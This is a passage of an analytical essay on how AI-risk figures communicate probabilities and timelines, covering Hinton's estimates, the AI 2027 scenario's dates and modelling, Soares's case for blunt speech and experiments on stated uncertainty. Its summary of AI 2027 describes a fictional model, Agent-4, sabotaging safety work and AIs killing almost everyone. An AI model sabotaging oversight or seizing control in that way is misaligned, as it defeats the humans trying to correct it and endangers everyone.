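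Either way, listeners usually hear only the lower figure. When BBC Radio 4 asked Hinton how likely an AI apocalypse was, he answered "10% to 20%", ZME Science reports. Listeners will assume that a Nobel laureate's estimate reflects his own expertise, but his own reasoning gives a figure at least two and a half times as high. Vera, the invented researcher, would be at fault for leaving that impression uncorrected. Hinton has the excuse that he disclosed both numbers publicly in the 2024 video, but few radio listeners will have seen it.

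Hinton has also used the figure for different outcomes. La Nouvelle Tribune describes his December 2024 estimate as a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. In 2025 remarks quoted by TechSpot, he gave the same range, with no time period, for the chance that "these things will take over", and called it "just a wild guess". Takeover should be at least as likely as extinction by takeover, and both should be more likely over a longer period. Unlike Christiano, Hinton tends to give the same estimate for different questions.

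Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Huang was criticising the evidence for the number, not accusing Hinton of saying different things to different people. Hinton had already conceded much of this criticism by calling the number a guess.

### "Maybe a year"

On 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke at a private briefing on Capitol Hill. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* had announced it as a bipartisan event for senators, with the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also speaking. When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports the exchange, citing NBC News, and separately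 quotes him as saying that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years".

Some reports did not separate the two answers. In Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, an editor combined them into one quotation, so that Hinton appears to tell Turkish readers that superintelligence will come in a few years, or maybe in one year but not much more. He had given one year as the time left to pass laws.

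Twelve days after the briefing, Hinton and 21 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less. Press reports said the paper treats such an explosion as far from certain. That phrase doesn't occur in the main text, but it is a fair summary, because the paper refers to "much uncertainty" and calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

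Much of the uncertainty concerns the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Once AI systems do all the research, better systems amount to a larger research workforce, but discoveries also become harder to make. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited data and simplified models, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the explosion. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger one, though newer systems are "likely approaching" it.

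The paper and the briefing are consistent on the main point, and nobody seems to have said otherwise. Hinton told the lawmakers how long they had to act, whereas the paper discusses whether an explosion will happen. A town can have one year to build a flood wall even if a flood is unlikely, because the wall takes time to build and is useless after the flood. The time left to act runs until the earliest date on which people are unwilling to risk being unprepared, minus the time preparation takes, so it can be much shorter than the expected wait for the event.

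The paper supports that reasoning but does not endorse the number. It says that safeguards can take years to establish, that governments must prepare in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and that the window for action may close once one begins. It sets no deadline. The closest it comes is a tentative extrapolation that AI systems will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

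The two differ more in how sure they sound. Hinton told reporters after the briefing that AI was designing better AI, and that "it is going to get out of control unless we do something". Chan and colleagues write that humanity *could* lose control, and they also list reasons why it might not, such as AI systems speeding up safety research or becoming superhuman only in narrow fields. Hinton left out that doubt, though his claim was conditional. Part of the gap may come from the format, because a paper with 22 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, can include only claims that all of them accept. Hinton was speaking for himself, and he would be expected to sound surer because he puts the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning alone.

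By November he was deferring in the opposite direction, to a more alarming forecast. He said that he had been the one scaring people by telling them AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but that Christiano's lectures had put it at perhaps 18 months, which was "terrifying". He promised to pass this on that Friday in Dublin, where he was due to brief the heads of the EU's 27 member states. His ten-year figure for when AI might surpass people doesn't contradict the "maybe a year" he had said in Washington that lawmakers had to act, but a listener who heard both might well be puzzled.

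Hinton named Christiano as his source, so he was more open about his reasoning than when he gave the BBC a range without saying whose opinions had gone into it. News coverage did not always repeat the credit. In the headline of Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, which follows a report in the Telegraph, the "godfather" warns that AI could take control of the world in three years, the period Christiano gave in his lecture. Readers who had seen both men in the news that week could easily have thought that two eminent scientists had each reached the same alarming forecast, when Hinton was largely repeating Christiano.

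## The scenario "AI 2027" and its authors' later dates

A forecast date can mislead in the same way as a P(doom), because a forecaster can honestly sum up the same beliefs with any of several years. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published online on 3 April 2025. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than human researchers could alone. In early 2027 the systems come close to doing all the company's programming, and China steals the best one. OpenBrain's systems then speed up their own development so much that the company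 has a superintelligence within about a year. Researchers find signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep racing China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humans stay in control. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave several reasons for writing two endings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, including a worry that a single ending would make the authors look more confident than they were.

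### Why the story takes place in 2027

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when the team began drafting the scenario in January 2024. That means he thought AGI was 50% likely to arrive by then. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028. Lifland's was 2031.

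The team considered moving the story back a year. Kokotajlo later explained on a forum that this would have taken a lot of extra work on a nearly finished draft without changing any of its implications. He said they would have rewritten it if their modelling had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. They decided 2027 could stay because it was still his modal year, the single most likely one.

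An invented forecast shows how the mode and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, then 16% for 2027, 14% for 2028 and 11% for 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. No other year has as much as 16%, so the modal year is 2027. The running total reaches only 40% by the end of 2028, and it passes one half during 2029:

10 + 16 + 14 + 11 = 51.

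So the median year is 2029. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 84% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year.

The mode usually comes before the median in forecasts like this because a project can run decades late but can't finish decades early. A forum commenter compared it to planning a job at work. Somebody might add up the steps and get four months, but would tell the boss six because something unforeseen will probably go wrong. A story has to be about particular events, so it tends to leave out unforeseen delays, as the four-month estimate does.

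The mode is also less stable than the median. If the forecaster swapped the figures for 2027 and 2028, the mode would move back by a year, but the median would remain 2029. A change in someone's modal year may therefore reflect a very small change of mind.

### Was it disingenuous to use the mode?

One forum reader asked why the story wasn't set in 2029 or 2030, given that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors answered that choosing the mode is fine as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are transparent about it. The invented forecaster would meet the percentile condition, since 2027 covers the 10th to the 26th percentile. The co-author added that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not an average of the team's.

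In a later edit, the co-author admitted it would probably have been reasonable to push for a compromise date. Another commenter had argued that it was important to tell people things could get crazy very soon. The co-author had given this some weight at the time but wasn't sure it had made a difference. The co-author also said choosing a date that would spread well had not been an explicit consideration.

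The reader would still have preferred a later date, fearing that the public would dismiss the authors if 2027 passed uneventfully. Someone replied that it can be just as prudent to warn people about a danger that might arrive sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. That is a good reason to publish a story about an early arrival, and also to tell readers that the authors think it will probably come later.

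The authors did tell readers about their later dates, though not prominently. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the first footnote on the website gave the later median, and that he explained the difference between mode and median to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. He had also posted about it on a forum. The footnote was there at publication, so the authors did not invent the distinction after people complained.

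In the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the authors call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". An expandable box beside the end of 2026 describes how, during 2027, the AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors write that this "represents roughly our median guess" but that it could happen up to about five times slower or faster. They seem to mean the speed of the change, not the year it begins. But a reader who skipped the footnote and didn't already know that the authors' medians were later could easily take the box to mean that 2027 was the median year.

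The box is one of several places where the authors stress their uncertainty. They describe the scenario as one of many possible futures and compare their task to predicting a third world war. Readers could learn from these warnings that events might go differently, but not that the authors thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a sentence to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Including that sentence from the start would have prevented most of the confusion.

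Another defence is that a scenario is not a forecast. A member of the project wrote that AI 2027 was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027". It was still more than an illustration. Lifland told AXRP that on the most important points, including the timeline, the authors tried to describe what they thought most likely, whether that meant the mode or the median. They treated the details differently. They had to give the AIs specific goals, for example, and he recalled thinking the ones they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Critics can therefore fairly treat the date as a claim about when AGI would arrive, though they would be wrong to hold the authors to each detail.

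### The title

The title "AI 2027" only names a year, unlike the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which makes a claim. People have to guess from the title what the authors think will happen that year.

Yudkowsky was one of the harshest critics of "AI 2027". In a forum thread about his earlier attack on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, he wrote that he had shaken his head at the title because it meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains. He accused the writers of "pretending to be a prophet" at the expense of more cooperative people. He had not complained to them because he didn't expect it to have any effect.

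Kokotajlo was surprised. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error of his. Oliver Habryka, whose team designed the website, argued instead that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, to create urgency and to let others correct them if it doesn't arrive.

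The authors had used a survey to help choose the name, and Kokotajlo looked up his answers. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 post "What 2026 looks like", and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". Only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", had no year in it, though its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com. With hindsight, he thought it was the only one of the three that would have been better than "AI 2027". He recalled that that title had been one of his favourites until discussions convinced him that the name should be short and include "27".

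The effort of rewriting explains why the story's events stayed in 2027, but it does not fully excuse the title, which would have taken almost no effort to change. The authors deliberately put the year in the title when at least two of them had later median forecasts.

Yudkowsky's complaint is about what will happen to the authors' reputation, not whether they misled anyone. Another commenter doubted that the title would matter much, arguing that nobody will hold the year against the authors if AI has become alarming by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would not have saved them if it hasn't. The second claim is debatable, since a forecast for 2029 would still have two years to run. One participant in the thread thought that Yudkowsky had implied short timelines himself, through a bet about 2030 and a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten, while claiming to have said only "I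 don't know".

### How much the models supported the story

The authors published five research supplements with the story, one of which forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that supplement and its code. He knew that none of the authors had 2027 as their median, but he objected that they presented the story as the product of rigorous modelling when the modelling supported it much less well than readers would think.

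His clearest example is a graph that appeared on the website and that Alexander and Kokotajlo shared. It showed the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, with a curve rising steeply into the future. Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction". According to the caption, each doubling in length would be 15% easier than the one before, but the model used 10%. None of the published code produced the graph. Lifland told titotal that the graph was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. He then ran simulations to check, agreed that the curve was not representative of them, and apologised.

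The write-up also shows a curve fitted to past scores on RE-Bench, a set of tests of how well AI systems do research engineering. The curve appears to predict when AI will match the best humans. The simulations used dates that the forecasters chose themselves instead of that prediction, and in one case the most likely date was about half a year earlier than the curve's. At first titotal called this a falsehood. He withdrew the word when he found the chosen dates in a table, but he still thought the write-up implied that the model used the curve.

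He also found that one assumption was doing a great deal of the work. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. Added together, an infinite number of doublings would take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI can handle tasks of any length within four years, however short the tasks it can do now. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a starting ability sixty billion times worse. The median date for a superhuman coder moved later, to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, so a reader who looked only at the peak of the graph would have learned almost nothing about present-day AI.

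Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but they stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They thought the difficulty of extending AI to longer tasks could plausibly level off, since going from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year ones may well be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. Someone who rejected that idea completely but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland had by then revised the model, and the new versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. If those figures are roughly right, the critique weakens the graphs much more than it weakens the warning that superhuman coders could arrive by 2027.

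Another forum commenter was not satisfied with this reply. He had no objection to smart people with a good record publishing their intuitions, but he thought "the marketing around it was kind of misleading". When Lifland asked which parts, the commenter replied that Alexander and others had cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously. In his view, this suggested that the forecast came out of the research, when the research had only informed it.

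Lifland agreed that the timelines supplement did not say prominently that it relied on judgement calls as well as measured trends. He had assumed this was obvious of any such forecast. He pointed out that the first graph showed three forecasts, including one from the group FutureSearch with a median of 2032. He said he might add a disclaimer but was reluctant because it "might update non-rationalists too much toward thinking it's useless". By non-rationalists he meant people outside the community around LessWrong.

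This is close to what critics of AI risk researchers allege. Lifland gave forum readers a qualification that he hesitated to give the public because of how the public might react. In his favour, he wrote this on an open forum, worried in the same comment that he might be rationalising, and said that he had not considered a disclaimer before publication. So the original omission looks like an oversight, though leaving the disclaimer out after that exchange would have been deliberate.

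Habryka described the timelines model to other forum users as a rough sanity check, similar to a quick estimate in the middle of a blog post. Kokotajlo thought this undersold it, because the team had written the story and the supplements side by side for months and each had influenced the other. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of computing power went more or less straight into the story, while the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning.

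### What different readers would have believed

The authors were not sure when superhuman AI would arrive. Kokotajlo expected it about a year after 2027, and Lifland about four years after. People who saw only the title would probably have thought that the authors expected it in 2027, and perhaps that they were sure of it.

People who read the whole scenario but not the footnotes would have had a much better idea of how uncertain the authors were. Most would still have taken 2027 for the authors' central estimate, given the words "best guess" and the box with its "median guess". That would have been a fairly small error about Kokotajlo's view but a large one about Lifland's, and nothing in the main text showed how far the two disagreed.

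The timelines supplement gave several forecasts with medians years apart, so its readers were less likely than anyone else to be wrong about the dates. They were also the readers most likely to misjudge the evidence, because anyone who worked through the fitted curves and simulations without checking the code could reasonably have concluded that the dates came from measured trends, when the forecasters' intuitions had played a large part.

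### The January 2026 correction

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline said a "leading AI expert" had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

The AI Futures Project published a correction in January because some articles had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Several had compared the old modal year, 2027, with a different kind of figure, such as Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a change of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from the middle of 2027 makes the change look like three and a half years.

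Several papers had also credited Kokotajlo with dates that the new model's website displayed by default, which were based on Lifland's estimates. These dates came from running the model once with every input set to its median value, so they were not Lifland's median dates, which can differ greatly from the result of such a run. Suppose, for example, that a project has two stages and that each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, and adding the medians gives four. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, so the median for the whole project is ten.

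The authors called the comparison of modes with medians "wrong, but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. That is fair, since the journalists could have found the old medians, but the most visible number the authors had given them was the one in the title. The authors also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default.

### The dates since publication

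The project has published median forecasts for Kokotajlo and Lifland, each with the date it was made. The other authors thought 2027 was plausible and close enough to the most likely year to put their names to the story. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | What it measures | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
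|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | Median, AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | Mode, AGI | 2027 | 2027 or close to it |
| April 2025 (publication) | Median, AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Median, AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Median, AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Median, AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Median, automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
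| April 2026 | Median, automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Even the AGI rows don't all forecast exactly the same event. Kokotajlo's 2028 date was originally his median for an "intelligence explosion", which the project counts as the same forecast. The automated coder is an earlier milestone than AGI, so comparing Kokotajlo's December 2030 date with his mid-2028 date would greatly exaggerate how much his view changed in early 2026.

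In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's change as early 2032 to mid-2030. The pair had now revised their dates in both directions within a year, which makes it hard to accuse them of only moving the dates later.

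The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. The authors estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in their scenario. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo treated this as one piece of evidence among several, and it moved his own forecast only one month earlier. The authors also admitted that some predictions had been wrong, such as that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026.

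Kokotajlo's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. He estimated that AI currently makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiplier minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of about 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives roughly May 2028. The full model is more complicated, but Kokotajlo was struck that all three of its methods gave him nearly the same date.

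In the August update, the authors also admit that they had never made clear whether their earlier dates were forecasts of what would actually happen, including any government action to slow AI down, or of what would happen if progress went as fast as was technically feasible. Their supplements implied the first, but some of the authors had been assuming the second. From then on, all their forecasts would assume the fastest feasible progress. Quoting the new dates without that condition may make AGI sound closer than the authors think it is.

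A commenter on the update noted that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than two and a half years away. That puts it in early 2029 at the latest, not much later than his median when he published the scenario. The commenter also said that Kokotajlo and Lifland were no closer to agreeing, and one of the authors replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". Another commenter suggested that a group addressing the public should probably have a simpler, unified message, but would much rather see forecasters publish different views without pressure to conform.

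## The defence that the public needs plain claims

People accused of overstating the danger from AI often point to their audience. Soares preferred "we'd die" to a caveat about aliens, and Lifland hesitated over a disclaimer because outsiders might decide that the forecast was useless. The defence rarely appears in full, but it seems to need four premises:

- Lay readers have very little time for a warning.
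- Caveats about remote scenarios confuse them.
- They hear a hedged warning as no warning at all.
- A speaker may drop any qualification that would not change what the reader ought to do.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same dilemma to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats, but also want to prevent a disaster, which takes media coverage, and that the media reward frightening scenarios and simplified statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. "I hope that means being both," he added. Critics often quoted the passage without that last sentence to argue that climate scientists allow themselves to lie.

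### Time and confusion

The first premise, that time is short, is true, but it isn't enough to support the defence. Having little time is a reason to use fewer words, and sounding certain saves hardly any. Adding "probably" to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would lengthen it by one word. Hinton needed only a moment to say "10% to 20%" on the radio. Explanations take longer, such as why an AI might spare a few people. A shortage of time is therefore a much better excuse for leaving out scenarios than for leaving out probabilities.

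The second premise is plausible for outsiders, but simplifying can also confuse people. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes from a reader with a background in social science and national security who had thought little about AI risk. The reviewer found the book pleasant to read but thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had put ease ahead of precision, which left some points unclear. "The trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop," the reviewer wrote. In one of the book's analogies, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they ended up drinking diet soda sweetened with sucralose. The reviewer objected that evolution's real target was reproduction, and that sucralose may bring overfed people closer to it.

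The reviewer also looked for an argument that an AI would want to survive, couldn't find one, and felt they must be missing something. Commenters explained in a few sentences that an AI with almost any goal will fail to achieve that goal if somebody switches it off. A plain statement like this would probably have helped the reviewer more than another parable. This is only one unusually careful reader, but nothing in the review suggests that more caveats would have made the book harder to follow.

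### Soares on courage

The third premise is stronger. Scott Alexander, in his review of the book, admits that he shrugs off warnings about falling sperm counts and dying insects, even when the people giving them say that a 5–10% risk would justify changing everything. Most people hear too many such warnings to investigate them all. Similarly, a commenter on a post by Soares said that people hear appeals to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster so regularly that they have learned to ignore them.

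That post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), came out a few months before the book, and MIRI also published it on its own website. Soares urges people who fear AI to say what they actually believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He thinks listeners notice shame, and that if a speaker treats the danger as embarrassing to believe in, listeners will too.

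He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years. The guests had misjudged their listener, but the official was already worried, so the story doesn't show that blunt talk changes anyone's mind.

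Soares's other evidence is the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. People with a loose personal connection to them, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares also reports that famous people who got a cold email mostly did not reply, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that a blunt book can win over serious people, which surprised at least one of his friends in policy. It doesn't show that a more hedged book would have done worse, because nobody sent one out.

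The friend had helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that, by Soares's description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance attacked AI regulation for helping China or established companies and seemed not to realise that anyone was worried about extinction. He asks why people would propose annual reports if they really believed that everyone was going to die. He accepts that he and his friend could each fit the episode to what they already thought, so it didn't settle anything.

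A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares had no firm view on whether a stronger bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight. If his memory is right, he favoured candour even though he expected it to lose votes.

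### Candour and certainty

Soares's advice resembles the simplification defence but would often forbid what that defence allows. His test is whether the speaker has named the central problem and conveyed how bad it is "as you perceive it". In a footnote he says that courage is compatible with telling a senator that "you don't have to agree with me". His examples of cowardice are all understatements, such as calling the danger an unlikely extreme case when the speaker believes it is substantial. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and announces that everyone will die would also fail his test.

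One commenter who rejects the book's central claim still strongly agreed with him about this. The commenter thought people should work out which position they are willing to stand behind and state it without embarrassment, even if that position is only that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

Shlegeris objected to a different part of the advice, the post's original recommendation to share concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". He thought it a mistake to present a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. He prefers to state his concerns plainly while indicating that some, such as "AI is a huge deal", are easier to accept than others, such as the idea that an AI might want to take people's resources.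 He admitted that someone had criticised him for making the same mistake in a talk.

Soares replied that people who argue all day about whether the risk is 25% or 90% can forget how much they agree on, and then give an elected official a vague answer. He didn't want anyone to pretend, but he thought they would do better to start by saying that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that this kind of forgetting explained much of the vagueness he had seen, and he didn't know anyone who spoke timidly to officials because of it.

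Commenters in the same thread challenged one of Soares's own plain claims. He had written that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the chance of danger is "really small". One commenter named a well-known sceptic who had put it at around 1%, and another reported meeting educated people who put it at 1% or less. Soares replied that he had said "most anyone", which allows for exceptions. Someone else objected to his advice to cite Nobel laureates and leading researchers, arguing that others in the field disagree with them and that many listeners can recognise cherry-picking.

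### Experiments on stated uncertainty

Experiments can isolate the effect of bluntness better than anecdotes can, at least for simpler claims, because two conversations differ in many other ways. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others also saw a sentence saying that the number was uncertain. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range.

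This counts against the idea that people discard any claim with a hedge attached. It also suggests that "10 to 20%" is a better hedge than "possibly". But official figures differ from extinction claims. Readers know that there is a true number of migrants and that statisticians can estimate it, whereas nobody can work out the chance of extinction by counting past cases. The range around an official figure also tends to be narrow, while two AI researchers may put the risk at 2% and 98%. Finally, the experiments measured trust, and campaigners want people to act.

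Predictions about sea levels are a closer comparison. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) showed forecasts to a representative sample of Americans. Giving both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of the message. But the benefit disappeared when participants also read that nobody could quantify the full effects, because storm surges are unpredictable. An honest AI forecaster often has to make a similar admission. Christiano gives percentages and then says he has no model that could make them precise or stable.

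Disagreement among experts may matter more than whether an author hedges. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that numerical error ranges tended to do no harm and sometimes helped, whereas disagreement among scientists regularly had negative effects. An author can't remove that disagreement by sounding sure, and readers of a book that calls its thesis "an easy call" will learn of it from the first hostile review.

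A direct test would give randomly chosen people different versions of the same warning, saying that AI "will kill everyone", "has a 20% chance of killing everyone" or "could kill everyone". Experimenters would then ask what they believed, whether they trusted the author, and which policies they supported. The experimenters should also show every participant a 2% estimate from a second expert and repeat the questions, because a confident claim may do well on its own but badly once someone has contradicted it.

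### Moving the Overton window

Another defence of bold statements, from Raemon, is that measured ones do not move the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed. If everyone says only what is already respectable, nothing shifts that range. According to a commenter on Soares's post, boldness raises the risk that people worried about AI will lose the argument but lowers the risk that the argument never happens.

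Another commenter there had struggled behind the scenes to get words like "extinction" and even "AGI" into a report written mostly in 2023. The commenter thought that by 2025 honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted on this subject. Soares's friend from SB 1047 was more careful, noting that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

It is unclear how much anyone's choice of words contributed to the change. One person in the thread credited it almost entirely to AI systems getting better. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and he guessed that people who showed them demonstrations and spoke bluntly had caused much of the shift. But he also said the conversation changed markedly after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models attracted attention.

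Even if Raemon is right, his argument is a reason to say unwelcome things, which people can do without being overconfident. The claim that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone was also well outside the Overton window a few years ago. Anyone who believed it could have widened the window by giving that figure.

Some people want campaigners to stay inside the Overton window. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reviewer called Nomads Vagabonds in effect endorsed the first two parts of the book but strongly opposed its policy demands. The reviewer thought people who expect an apocalypse should make whatever compromises help them win. If some people make extreme demands as a tactic, listeners may begin to suspect everyone who makes them. In a discussion under *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a participant considered the slogan "defund the police".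 Some of its users were probably trying to stretch the window, while others sincerely thought policing was that unjust, and it is hard to separate the content of such a statement from the strategy behind it. Yudkowsky appears to mean what he asks for, so he has more to lose than most if officials start treating every large demand as an opening bid.

### "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?"

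The economist and blogger Noah Smith thinks that clear warnings about superintelligence do harm. He said so to Liron Shapira, host of the programme Doom Debates, in an interview Shapira published as *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* Smith accused Shapira and Yudkowsky of addressing Washington "the way you would treat a LessWrong discussion" and achieving nothing by it. He insisted that this would be a mistake even if they were completely right about the danger, because the more clearly they explained it, the less likely policymakers would be to act.

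Smith argues that governments don't take drastic action against things that have never happened. People had warned officials that somebody might fly planes into buildings, but little changed until somebody did. He advises choosing the best policy first and then working backwards to whatever message will make officials adopt it. He would begin with terrorists using AI agents to make a virus, which is closer to things people have seen. He doubts that a policymaker who isn't frightened by that will be frightened by a "machine god".

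This is almost exactly what Soares calls cowardice. One of his examples is a person who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but talks about terrorists and bioweapons because everyone can agree on those. Shapira would be doing this, though Smith would not, since an engineered virus is his main worry. An official who later heard Shapira on superintelligence might reasonably ask why he had not mentioned it before. Soares expects that sort of delay to damage credibility.

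Smith also overstates his history. Many countries banned cloning human babies before anyone had cloned one. But those bans cost hardly anybody money, whereas stopping AI development would cost a great deal, so his rule may hold for the expensive cases that matter here.

Smith's best evidence is that people he meets in Washington begin by asking whether he is one of "the Yudkowsky people". Shapira answered that some people there support MIRI's message but aren't comfortable saying so in public yet. Soares likewise says that members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it. All three rely on private conversations that nobody else can check, and what people tell a visitor depends partly on who the visitor is.

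Smith's own change of mind is a small piece of evidence for his view, because a vivid account of one danger seems to have distracted him from another. He used to put the risk of human extinction at about 0.1% and the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%. He now gives roughly 10% to a catastrophe that at least some people would probably survive. He says that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept him thinking about an alien superintelligence, which he still finds unlikely to kill anyone, when he should have been thinking about people misusing obedient AI agents. He changed his mind when he saw how long agents could work unsupervised towards a goal that a person had set.

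Scott Alexander noticed that each side in these arguments thinks its own message is also the better publicity. More moderate researchers think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested evasions and might respond to somebody who speaks without ambivalence. They can't both be right about every audience, and neither has evidence that would show which audiences it is right about.

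### Whether 20% would do as well

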